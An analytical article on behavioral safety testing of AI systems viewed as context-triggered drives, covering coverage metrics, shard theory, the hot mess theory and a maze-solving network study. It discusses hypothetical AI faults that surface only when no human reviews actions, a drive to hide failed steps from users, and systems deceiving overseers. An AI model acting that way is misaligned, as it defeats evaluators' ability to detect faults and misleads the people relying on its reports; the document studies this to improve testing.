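# Behavioral testing coverage for AI systems governed by context-triggered drives

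## Drives, triggers and test coverage

Behavioral testing means judging an AI system by how it responds to inputs, without examining its internal computations. Before a release, developers and outside evaluators set up situations, let the system act, and compare what it does with a standard of safe conduct. They can't test every situation. Coverage is the share of relevant situations they have tested.

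The value of a given level of test coverage depends on what produces the behavior being tested. Some researchers describe trained AI systems as collections of context-triggered drives. Each drive is a learned influence on the system's choices that is active only in some situations, and its trigger is the set of features that activates it. The rival view is that a system is a unified optimizer, whose choices in all situations serve one fixed goal. If a system is a collection of drives, it can seem that testers can check safety one kind of situation at a time, by examining each drive where it is active.

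### How drives form

The idea comes largely from shard theory, a research program that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022, first as an account of people. According to the summary in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), human values are shards, or influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center responds and the thoughts that led there grow stronger, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. Over time these thoughts form a shard that is active around friends.

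In *Shard Theory*, Udell works through a simpler case. A newborn has reward circuitry fixed by its genes and a cortex that starts out more or less random, so its first movements are random too. When a lollipop reaches its tongue, the sugar sets off the reward circuitry, and the brain must assign credit among its recent computations. Udell supposes that it uses a crude rule, strengthening whatever is running now that was not running a moment ago. One computation strengthened this way responded to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field by moving the hand toward it. That computation is more likely to run the next time a red disk appears, and it gains more strength if it brings in more sugar. Computations also chain together. If crying brought the lollipop within reach, the crying and the reaching both gain strength, and the combination responds to a wider range of circumstances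 than either did alone.

In this story the trigger is the red disk. The sugar reinforced the computation, but the computation can respond only to what it detects, so a red disk that is not a lollipop would presumably trigger it too. The child also does not acquire a general aim of getting reward. Shard theorists likewise think that reward strengthens some of an artificial network's computations over others during training, and that the trained network then runs those computations whether or not they still bring reward. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a critical summary of the theory, gives the extreme case in which developers replace the reward with one that is never given, and says that under some training methods the system would behave exactly as before.

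The same summary raises two difficulties. Credit assignment is imprecise, so training also strengthens useless actions that happened to come just before a reward. But the theory defines shards by their past usefulness, so it would not count those actions as part of a shard. More seriously, the definition is so broad that it yields few predictions an experiment could refute. Shard theory works better as a way of thinking about training than as a tested theory.

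A behavioral definition of "drive" is enough for testing. A system has a drive to please its user if, under certain conditions, its choices lean toward what the user would like to hear. The drive need not be a separate part of the network, since this pattern could appear whether each drive has its own circuit or all the circuits are entangled.

### One goal or many

Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope on the AXRP podcast, asked whether very capable AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires." A utility optimizer has one consistent ranking of possible outcomes and chooses the action it expects to lead to the highest-ranked outcome. Its goal stays the same across situations, while a system of drives weighs considerations differently depending on the context. Varied behavior does not by itself distinguish the two,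 because an optimizer also acts differently when different situations call for different means to its goal.

Context-triggered drives, or shards, are not sharply distinct from a utility function. Udell regards shards as the form a utility function takes in a mind too small to hold a complete one. He argues that if a person's shards reached perfect compromises with one another, the person would behave roughly like an optimizer of a blended goal. His example of imperfect compromise is someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. The person's other values limit the drinking by keeping alcohol out of sight, but this fails once a drink is present.

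People disagree about whether today's language models are nearer one end or the other, and much of the disagreement is opinion. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a 2026 forum discussion, one participant judged that shard theory describes current models' decisions fairly well. The participant expected more capable and reflective systems to drift toward maximizing some goal, and offered an argument for this but no experiment.

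The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, is a more general account. In this model, cognitive patterns gain or lose influence over a system's behavior through selection. A pattern may be a narrow habit or something as broad as reasoning about how to earn reward. Broad patterns can do well when training spans many environments, provided that what a system learns in one carries over to the rest. The model therefore leaves open whether training produces many narrow drives, a few broad ones or something close to a single goal.

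Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a mathematical treatment of selection on behavior, with a different purpose but a useful structure. In each generation, every copy of an agent faces the same situation $s$, which comes up with probability $\pi(s)$. Each copy either completes its task or observes a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards one of the two actions, the copies that took it leave $m$ copies each, and the others leave none. Write $f(s)$ for the share of copies that choose the task and $p(s)$ for how often the environment rewards that choice. The long-run growth rate of the population is then

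$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,\big[\log m + p(s)\log f(s) + (1-p(s))\log(1-f(s))\big],$$

and it is highest when $f(s)=p(s)$ in every situation. If the environment rewards the task 80 percent of the time, the fastest-growing population sends 80 percent of its copies to the task. Any other division costs growth:

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s)\,\|\,f(s)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they agree.

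The factor $\pi(s)$, the frequency of situation $s$, matters for testing because behavior in rare situations can stay badly fitted for a long time. Suppose a population splits its copies evenly where the best split is 80 to 20, a mismatch of about 0.19. If the situation arises every second generation, the loss is about 0.1 per generation. If it arises once in a thousand generations, the loss is about 0.0002, and the population takes about five hundred times as long to fall equally far behind. However, if all copies take the same action in some situation, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the other action, however rare the situation is. Both results come from an idealized model in which $f(s)$ can take any value in one situation without affecting its value in another. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so its behavior in each cannot be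 set independently.

### An office assistant

A made-up example helps to keep the terms apart. Imagine an AI assistant that handles email, files and calendars for a company's staff. Purely for illustration, give it four drives: to finish the task, to please the user, to respect permissions, and to avoid admitting failure. Describe each situation it meets by twelve yes-or-no features:

- the request is urgent;
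- the document is confidential;
- the recipient lacks permission to see it;
- the recipient works outside the company;
- the user is a senior manager;
- the user sounds annoyed;
- an earlier step has failed;
- the user has asked for a progress report;
- the action is irreversible;
- no person will review the action;
- the instruction comes from inside a file and not from the user;
- the task has already taken many steps.

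Twelve such features have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. (A real list would probably have fewer, since some features rule others out.)

The drive to finish the task is active almost everywhere. The drive to respect permissions needs a confidential document or a recipient who lacks permission, and the drive to avoid admitting failure needs something to have failed. Often several are active together. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes one proposal for what happens then, while leaving open whether real networks work that way. Each active drive adds to the scores of the actions it favors, and the network converts the totals into probabilities:

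$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_k b_k(a,x)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\sum_k b_k(a',x)\big)}.$$

Here $b_k(a,x)$ is what drive $k$ adds to the score of action $a$ in situation $x$, and it is zero when the trigger is absent. Suppose the drive to finish the task adds 2 to the score for sending a confidential file, and the drive to respect permissions adds 3 to the score for withholding it. The weaker drive still affects the choice, so the assistant withholds the file with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 73 percent, and sends it with probability 27 percent. A tester who tried this request once would most likely see nothing wrong.

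### Kinds of situation

A behavioral test of the assistant might give it a mock mailbox, ask it to forward a salary file to someone who isn't allowed to see it, and record whether it sends the file. The test represents a kind of situation, meaning a class of inputs that testers treat as alike and sample from together, such as all requests to send confidential documents to unauthorized people.

Testers decide where one kind of situation ends and another begins. Brennan and colleagues use a similar example, in which someone asks an assistant to share a document. The requests vary in urgency, in the sensitivity of the information and in whether the recipient is authorized. If each factor is either present or absent, there are eight kinds of situation. One team might list all eight, while another that considers urgency irrelevant lists only four. Suppose both teams run the same four tests, one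 for each combination of sensitivity and authorization, and none of the requests is urgent. The team that listed four kinds reports 100 percent coverage, and the team that listed eight reports 50 percent. If the drive to finish the task overrides the drive to respect permissions only under time pressure, the team reporting 100 percent has missed the failure, and its list doesn't show that urgent requests are untested.

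Every coverage figure depends in this way on how someone divided up the situations, and a finer division does not change that. The twelve features ignore the language of the request, the length of the conversation and the name of the file, so each of the 4,096 combinations still includes a wide variety of messages. Critics of coverage measures in deep learning also question whether such divisions suit neural networks at all. They argue that cutting the input space into discrete cells produces a space with few natural inputs and many adversarial ones, which are constructed to cause errors, and that coverage does not correlate with a network's error rate on natural inputs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes the claim about error rates, citing experiments in which coverage did correlate with test error on MNIST, a standard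 collection of handwritten digits. However, digits are very different from office requests, and a correlation with average error is weak evidence about rare unsafe acts.

### What coverage counts

The word "coverage" has at least three uses, and a test suite can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Input coverage is the share of listed situation types in which testers have run at least one test. It is the easiest coverage figure to raise and depends the most on the list. Measuring it against raw inputs is impractical for a system that reads text, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ different hundred-word strings.

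Combination coverage measures how features occur together in tests. The idea comes from software engineering. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Tool* (2012) notes that testing all possible combinations is nearly always intractable. Engineers instead test every combination of any $t$ features, with $t$ usually small, because evidence suggests that most software faults need only a few conditions to coincide. A set of tests that achieves this is called a covering array. Most existing test suites fall short of this, and *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, defines several ways to measure the shortfall. Its example uses four yes-or-no variables and four tests: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The table gives the paper's scores for these tests, along with three other scores calculated by counting.

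| What the percentage counts | Result for the same four tests |
|---|---|
| Values of single variables | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Settings of pairs of variables | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Settings of triples of variables | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Pairs with all four settings tested | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Complete combinations of all four variables | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Triples with all eight settings tested | 0 of 4 (0%) |

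These numbers are all correct, but "79 percent coverage" means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. The numbers differ more in larger systems. Kuhn and colleagues measured a suite of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The suite covered every combination of settings for 82 percent of the pairs of variables, but there are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible combinations of settings across all 82.

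A common way to write tests is to start from an ordinary case and change one thing at a time. For the office assistant, this takes 13 tests, one for a routine request with all twelve features absent and twelve more with one feature present in each. Kuhn and colleagues show that this method covers exactly three quarters of the pair settings, however many yes-or-no variables there are. For twelve features, that is 198 of 264. The missing 66 are all the cases in which two unusual features are present together, such as an annoyed user and a failed step, or a confidential document and an outside recipient.

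Researchers have since applied these measures to machine learning. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* proposes using them to check how thoroughly a model's training and test data cover combinations of attribute values, because a system's failure on an unanticipated input may be unacceptable in practice. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, use them to predict how well a model trained on one data set will perform on another, which extends the measures to the conditions a system will meet after release.

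Use coverage is the share of actual use that falls within the kinds of situation testers have tried. In the notation above, it is the sum of $\pi(s)$ over the tested situations, where $\pi(s)$ now stands for how often situation $s$ arises in deployment. It can differ greatly from combination coverage. If 41 of the assistant's 4,096 combinations account for 90 percent of staff requests, testing those 41 gives 1 percent coverage of combinations and 90 percent coverage of use. At 10,000 requests a day, 1,000 would still arrive under untested conditions. Calculating use coverage also requires an estimate of how people will use the system, which testers must usually make before many people have used it. And it counts requests equally, whatever is at stake, so an irreversible transfer of confidential files to an outsider adds as much to the total as a change to a lunch booking.

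## The argument for checking one situation at a time

Suppose the office assistant's drive to avoid admitting failure is active only when an earlier step has failed. To learn whether that drive is dangerous, a tester could set up various kinds of failed steps and watch what the assistant reports, ignoring the rest of its work. Doing the same for every drive would check the whole system, which would take a long time but, unlike testing every input, would be possible.

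This argument combines ideas from a machine learning researcher who doubts that intelligent systems will pursue fixed goals, the two founders of shard theory, and a roboticist writing in 1986. They had different purposes, and some would probably reject the conclusion.

### What the argument needs

The argument needs four premises:

- Testers can predict what triggers each drive and list the kinds of situation in which it is active.
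- The samples they test within each kind are representative of the inputs of that kind that arise in use.
- Drives act separately, or combine in a way simple enough to work out from separate tests.
- The drives and the conditions of use stay as they were during testing.

If these hold, clean tests in each kind of situation put a limit on how often the whole system fails. Let $\pi(s)$ again be the share of use that falls in situation $s$, and let $\varepsilon(s)$ be the highest failure rate there that the test results leave plausible. Let $u$ be the share of use that falls in unlisted situations, which no tester thought to include. The overall failure rate is then at most

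$$u + \sum_{s\ \text{listed}} \pi(s)\,\varepsilon(s),$$

since in the worst case the system fails every time it meets an unlisted situation. If $\varepsilon(s)$ is 1 percent for every listed kind and the list is complete, the system fails at most 1 percent of the time. If 5 percent of requests are of kinds nobody listed, the limit rises to nearly 6 percent, and no amount of further testing in the listed kinds can bring it below 5.

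A complete list makes $u$ zero. Representative samples let testers estimate $\varepsilon(s)$, and stability means the estimates still apply after release. The premise that drives combine in simple ways keeps the number of kinds of situation manageable. If testers can treat each of the assistant's twelve features separately, they need 13 kinds of situation, which takes 3,900 tests at 300 per kind. If they think any combination might matter, they need 4,096 kinds and about 1.2 million tests.

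The premises need not hold exactly, since a few unlisted situations or a slight change in use would only loosen the limit. But strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. For example, more tests on confidential files give no information about a kind of request missing from the list.

### Whether incoherent systems give warning

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, distinguished AI systems that could pursue the wrong goal very consistently from those whose behavior could serve no consistent goal. He called a system "supercoherent" if its behavior is much more consistent than that of any person or institution. Such a system might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests. He argued that incoherence is less likely to surprise people and "will be obvious at every stage of development."

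If that is right, testers of incoherent systems have a large advantage, because the faults will appear early. However, he made this claim as a remark in his closing discussion, and his experiment instead tested whether people judge more intelligent things to be less coherent.

Fourteen volunteers took part, most with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. One listed machine learning models, another listed non-human organisms, and two more listed well-known people and human institutions, for a total of 60 entities. Five volunteers ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person both listed organisms and ranked by intelligence. The coherence raters judged how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein kept his hypothesis from the volunteers and shuffled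 the list for each rater. Each rater judged only one of the two qualities, so that nobody would think about how they were related.

The raters judged the smarter entities less coherent within each category: living creatures, organizations and machine learning models. They also judged the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein calls the study a pilot, based on the subjective judgments of a small group of similar people. He adds that observers may mistake actions they don't understand for incoherent ones. For example, crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand less of what crows do.

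He also warns that a less coherent system could be more effective. In his rough formula, effectiveness is a system's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grew tenfold while that fraction fell from 80 to 40 percent, effectiveness would still grow fivefold. The trend might also reverse if very intelligent systems examined their own behavior and made it more consistent, which he thinks developers should treat as a warning sign.

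Even a much larger version of this study would not test the claim about visibility, since none of the volunteers had to find a fault or predict one. There is also good reason to doubt the claim, because people can know that a system is inconsistent without knowing where it is dangerous. Staff may learn within a week that their assistant gives uneven answers and still not know which request would lead it to send the salary file to an outsider.

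The claim is more plausible for random failures than for triggered ones. In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restates his hypothesis in terms of bias, meaning a consistent departure from what people want, and variance, meaning unpredictable behavior. He expects variance to dominate in very intelligent systems. Variance is easy to notice if it turns up wherever testers look, but a context-triggered drive need not produce any. It can cause the same harmful action every time its trigger is present and never otherwise, so the system behaves differently across situations but consistently within each one. If no developer happens to produce the trigger, nothing looks wrong at any stage.

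His description of language models creates a further problem for testing by situation. He writes that when the models behave unexpectedly, their behavior is sensitive to seemingly minor details of wording, sampling method and random seed. If so, a model may respond very differently to two requests that testers treat as alike. That supports his view that the models have no fixed goal, but it weakens the premise that a sample from one kind of situation represents other cases of that kind.

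Some critics think coherence is the wrong thing to watch. In a forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter preferred to look at how much a system influences its environment. The discussion also suggested that an agent might look less coherent while being more goal-directed and less like a machine that responds to stimuli. A sufficiently capable system might also act inconsistently on purpose. Anthropic has since replaced the theory's rankings with measurements of AI models. A 2026 critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this work essentially assumes away systems that deceive their overseers, for which a reassuring test result would be most misleading.

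### Faults a system can tolerate

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that a drive can work without being reliable in every situation. In his example, a person's value for candy consists of a few thousand small rules. One makes the person reach for candy in plain view, another makes candy a goal when the person is hungry and could get some, and a third makes the person salivate when they are hungry and hear the word "candy". If the salivation rule disappeared, or worked at a slightly different level of hunger, the person would still value candy. It matters more that the person can still recognize candy, that the value affects decisions in many situations, and that those situations come up.

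Turner contrasts this with a system that searches for whatever plan an evaluator will score highest. Such a system can exploit the evaluator's mistakes, because a bad plan that the evaluator overrates may outscore every good one. The evaluator therefore has to be right about every plan the system can think of. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The child who cares about her assessment gains by fooling her, while the child who cares about the work itself has no reason to look for ways to be fooled about it.

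On this view, a fault in a rarely active drive may do little harm, so testers can reasonably begin with common situations. But testers may still miss a fault that the system can tolerate, as another of Turner's examples shows. A man is kind and considerate except at one vacation home, where he becomes abusive toward his wife. Turner expects him to avoid the house and try to rid himself of the tendency, as long as he does not start out there and knows what happens when he goes. Someone who observed him everywhere else would find nothing wrong. The man can also stay away from the house, but an office assistant cannot choose the requests it receives, and a malicious user who discovered its trigger could supply it on purpose.

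Turner has gone further in online discussions, arguing that people can predict which goals will be active in a situation by considering which past reinforcement is relevant to it. For a network trained to find cheese in mazes, for example, it might matter whether the cheese is near the top-right corner. If such predictions were reliable, testers could list triggers by studying how developers trained the system. Turner says researchers should be building this skill now, but he does not claim that they already have it.

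He has also said that networks with many influences on their decisions seem much easier to align and much safer for humans. He argues that getting some of a system's motivations right should be easier than getting all of them right, and that the more motivations influence its decisions, the more likely it is that some of them are good.

One critic doubted that a few good drives would be enough. The critic said human values might have only a small share of the influence over the future, and that even a drive that cared about people might have to care in exactly the right way to prevent a disaster. Turner replied that this could mean two things. He rejected the idea that a system's values must hold up against every possible plan that might exploit them. But he found it plausible that small differences in how the good drives influence decisions would greatly change how well the system treats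 people, and he said those details might be very hard to get right. Another critic asked how conflicts between drives get resolved, and what would correct a drive that had learned a distorted version of human values. Turner agreed that these were good points.

The bargaining argument is about whether a system has some good drives, but safety testers mostly need to know whether it has any dangerous ones. Adding drives makes both more likely. If a system has ten independent drives, each with a 30 percent chance of caring about people and a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one cares about people and a 40 percent chance that at least one is dangerous. The caring drives help only if they are active at the same time as the dangerous one and strong enough to override it, and finding out whether they are requires testing them together.

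### Predictability without a complete list

In his interview with Filan, Quintin Pope described people as having parts with different preferences that are "situationally activated in predictable sorts of ways." A dieter may hide the Oreos because seeing one triggers an appetite that is otherwise inactive, just as a binge drinker keeps alcohol out of sight.

A tester can find out what triggers the appetite by putting an Oreo on the table. But this case fits less well with the premise that drives act separately, because one drive controls whether another becomes active. A tester who only observed a kitchen the dieter had arranged might never see the appetite, though it would appear in someone else's kitchen.

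Pope's optimism about AI depends on networks behaving consistently enough between training and new conditions for developers to find a workable training process by trial and error, not on developers listing triggers. He expects this consistency on theoretical grounds, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little as the input changes, and always being honest varies less than being honest except when the listener would not notice the lie. If he is right, behavior on a sample of requests should be a fair guide to behavior on similar ones.

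Filan replied that which policy is simpler depends on how one describes them. Always doing what human raters approve of is also a simple policy, and it departs from what people want wherever the raters are mistaken. Pope agreed that training pushes a system toward highly rated behavior, but doubted this would lead to anything as extreme as killing everyone. For a tester, this means clean results are representative only of cases the tester judges correctly. If the people grading the assistant's progress reports can't tell an honest account from a polished one, grading more reports of the same kind won't help.

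Filan also asked whether a person's drives might organize themselves into something like a single optimizer. Pope thought this would take too much computation, because it would require predicting all the contexts the person might later be in and searching what is probably an exponentially large space of possible inputs. He was explaining why drives are unlikely to merge, but testers who want a complete list of situations have much the same search to do, and they usually know less about the system's future than he was assuming.

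Pope's research plans at the time of the interview suggest that he did not expect testers to list everything in advance. He wanted automated tools to explore many possible branches of conversation with a model before and after further training, group the conversations by content, and look for differences. In his example, one group of conversations shows a fondness for geese. If 80 percent of that group comes from the retrained model and 20 percent from the original, the training has probably made the model fonder of geese, which the developers may never have thought to check. Pope also denies that shard theory guarantees good values. Because some people are evil, a theory of how people form values "isn't a framework that can rule out evil."

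### A precedent in robotics

Engineers were building and testing machines one behavior at a time long before shard theory. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought a mobile robot's control system should consist of a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. In this design, information passes along the chain from the sensors to the motors, so the robot cannot run until every part exists, and changing one part may force changes to its neighbors.

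Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the control system by behavior. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects. The builder debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The next layer makes the robot wander. It can read data from the layer below and replace some of that layer's internal signals with its own, while the lower layer keeps running as before. Later layers send the robot toward distant places that look reachable, and then build maps and plan routes. Brooks listed testability as an advantage of this design, and he used it to run a robot around laboratory areas and computer rooms.

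The method gives the builder a complete, working robot at every stage. When something goes wrong after an addition, the fault is probably in the new layer or its connections to the old ones. A higher layer takes control only by sending replacement signals, so if it produces nothing in time, the tested layers below keep the robot behaving sensibly, though less capably.

Brooks's precedent is strongest where testing can rely on the designer's knowledge of the system. Brooks knew what would trigger each behavior because he had specified it. His layers could affect one another only through connections he had drawn, so he could list every place where they might interfere. Adding a layer did not change the ones he had already tested. None of this holds for a trained network, which learns its drives together in shared parameters, with no diagram of the connections between them. Further training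 can change any drive.

Even with a diagram, separate tests were not enough. A higher layer can suppress the output of the obstacle-avoidance layer, so the finished robot may hit obstacles even if that layer passed every test on its own. Brooks gives the example of a robot inspecting railroad track, which should get off the track when it hears a train but must keep its balance as it does. An engineer who had tested balance on a quiet track and retreat on level ground would still need to test the two together. Brooks also advises builders to rethink either the connection between two parts or the division itself if the connection becomes nearly as complex as the parts. In a network whose drives share most of their machinery, there may be no division that meets this standard.

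### Would a single goal be easier to test?

When the same goal governs every choice an AI system makes, a test in one situation is evidence about all the others. Pope told Filan about a language model whose developers had pushed it too hard toward positive sentiment. It steered every conversation toward a wedding party, and when it couldn't find a way to, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding. Almost any conversation would have revealed the problem.

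Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a unified optimizer has a 50 percent chance of having a faulty goal, and that a faulty goal would produce visibly unsafe behavior in 10 percent of situations. Testers draw situations at random. If $p$ is the initial chance of a fault, $r$ is the share of situations in which it shows, and all $n$ tests are clean, the remaining chance of a fault is

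$$\frac{p(1-r)^n}{p(1-r)^n + 1-p}.$$

After 50 clean tests, $(1-r)^n$ is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so the chance of a faulty goal falls from 50 percent to about 0.5 percent.

Now suppose a system has 100 drives. Each has an independent 1 percent chance of being faulty, each is active in its own 1 percent of situations, and one test is enough to reveal a fault. Testers check 50 drives and find nothing wrong. Each of the other 50 still has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, so the chance that at least one of them is faulty is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39 percent. The table includes three variations on these examples.

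| Invented system | Chance of a fault before testing | Chance after 50 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| One goal; a fault shows in 10% of situations | 50% | 0.5% |
| One goal; a fault shows in 1% of situations | 50% | 38% |
| 100 independent drives; 50 tested | 63% | 39% |
| One goal; a fault shows only under a condition absent from the tests | 50% | 50% |
| 100 drives whose faults share a cause; 50 tested | 43% | 17% |

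The unified optimizer's advantage shrinks quickly as its fault becomes harder to see. If the fault shows in only 1 percent of situations, 50 clean tests leave a 38 percent chance that the goal is faulty, about the same as for the independent drives. A fault this hard to see is realistic because a bad goal and a good one often lead to the same action. An assistant whose goal is to be useful and one whose goal is to gain access to more files will both answer ordinary email politely.

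The number of situations a fault affects matters as well as its probability. Before testing, the optimizer whose fault shows in 10 percent of situations is expected to behave unsafely in 5 percent of all situations, which is half of 10 percent. For the system of independent drives, the expected share is only 1 percent. After 50 clean tests, the optimizer has the lower expected share, at about 0.05 percent compared with 0.5 percent for the drives. Testing the other 50 drives would remove that system's remaining risk, since in this example the list is complete and one test per drive is enough. So if the four premises hold, testing by situation works, but testers get its full benefit only if they check every drive on the list.

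Tests can't reveal the optimizer's fault if it depends on a condition that they lack. Suppose that a faulty goal leads to unsafe behavior only when no person will review the action. Testers record and review everything the system does, so a system with a faulty goal passes every test, just as one with a good goal does. In the formula, $r$ is zero, and the chance of a fault stays at 50 percent after 50 tests or 50,000. Sohl-Dickstein attributes this danger to supercoherent systems, which may seem cooperative until the difference between their goal and human interests becomes relevant. Even a small chance of such a fault limits what tests can establish. If one in ten faulty goals would stay hidden and the rest would show in 10 percent of situations, 50 clean tests leave a 9.5 percent chance of a fault, and no further number of clean tests can bring it below about 9.1 percent.

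The same tests will also miss any of the hundred drives that is triggered by a lack of review. A fault in that drive affects only the situations in which the drive is active, while a bad goal can affect every kind of choice once the condition holds. But the damage in any one situation is not limited. An assistant that misbehaves only when it is cleaning up old folders could still delete the company's records.

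Independence is also a strong assumption, since the same training produces all the drives. Suppose there is an even chance that the training was sound, leaving no faults, or careless, giving each drive a 2 percent chance of a fault. The average is still 1 percent per drive, but 50 clean tests are now evidence that the training was sound. The chance of a fault among the other 50 drives is therefore 17 percent, instead of the 39 percent it would be if faults were independent. If a test reveals a fault, testers should conclude that the training was careless and worry more about every unchecked drive. Greater separation between drives makes a fault in one less able to spread to other situations, but it also makes a clean test of one less reassuring about the rest.

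## How training sets the triggers

Turner proposed that people can predict a system's triggers from its training. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on a small maze-solving network, chat models, and models that learned to cheat at programming tasks.

### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse started at the bottom left, and the network earned a reward only when the mouse reached the cheese. For the network that later researchers studied most closely, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right during training. After training on 100,000 different mazes, this network found the cheese reliably. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

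Monte MacDiarmid, who worked on the later analysis, reported that the mouse always got the cheese when the cheese was inside the training block. Tests in mazes like the training mazes would therefore have suggested a network that simply seeks cheese, because heading for cheese inside that block is nearly the same as heading for the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for features of a maze that would predict which way the mouse went. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the old block and the mouse came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Three features held up across their analyses:

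- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The larger any of these three features was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese. Using all three, the regression correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4 percent of mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 percent of them, so the regression avoided a little over a third of the errors that guess would have made.

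This pattern fits shard theory fairly well. In training, the cheese was always near the corner and usually near the last fork, and the mouse is more strongly drawn to cheese in mazes that share those properties. The number of squares where the cheese could appear in training also mattered. Langosco and colleagues had trained other networks with the cheese confined to a single corner square or a two-by-two block, and Mini and colleagues found that those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region.

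*Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (Grietzer and Turner, 2023) describes the effect of distance as smooth, with no point at which the drive suddenly switches off. This is awkward for testers, who have to choose a cutoff between "cheese near the corner" and "cheese far from the corner" and treat all cases on the same side of it as alike.

### Predicting and explaining

Explaining a trigger after seeing it is easier than predicting it. The team identified the trigger's main features by watching videos of the trained mouse in new mazes. But an earlier post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), reports one behavioral experiment that Turner had proposed before the project began. Based on shard theory, he expected straight-line distance to the cheese to affect the mouse's behavior even after controlling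 for the number of steps. If the system were only minimizing the time to reward, its behavior would depend on the number of steps and not on how close the cheese looked on the screen.

Of the three features, the straight-line distance to the cheese, which Turner singled out in advance, has the least support. The first analysis found the effect he expected, but when Grietzer and Turner analyzed a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this feature out did not reduce accuracy, and they came to regard the evidence for it as weak. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region. The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner had the expected effect in all 13. The straight-line distance had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

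The team also wrongly expected a mouse at a fork far from the corner to be less likely to go for the cheese, since that situation resembles training less. The first regression gave the opposite result, which Grietzer and Turner later concluded was a statistical artifact.

Turner and colleagues also had an incomplete list of drives. They had expected one drive toward the cheese and one toward the corner, but in some mazes the mouse went to neither. They first set these cases aside as exceptions, then decided that this was a mistake and that the network's goals were richer than the two they had named. A tester who had listed two drives and checked both would have made the same mistake, even though the system had only one task and five possible actions.

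Before publishing the results, Turner described the training in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and invited readers to guess what the team had found. One reader, who had already talked to the team a little about the results, thought the mouse would go to the cheese when it was within about five squares and otherwise head for the top right. Another also expected a threshold distance. Both were right that closeness to the cheese would matter, but the team found that its effect declined gradually with distance instead of cutting off. At least one other reader named the offset between the cheese and the region where it had appeared during training, which is close to the strongest feature in the regressions. With good information about training, people could guess roughly what the triggers were, but they were less good at predicting how far each one reached.

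### Editing the cheese signal

Mini and colleagues also examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly follows the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers moved when the researchers moved the cheese. To check whether the rest of the network used this information, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

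Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other cheese circuits that the researchers did not find.

In another experiment, the researchers measured how the cheese changed the network's activity at the start of a maze, then subtracted that change at every later step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese, often behaving just as it did when there was none. Adding the change instead did not similarly increase the mouse's pursuit of the cheese, perhaps because the network could already detect it well.

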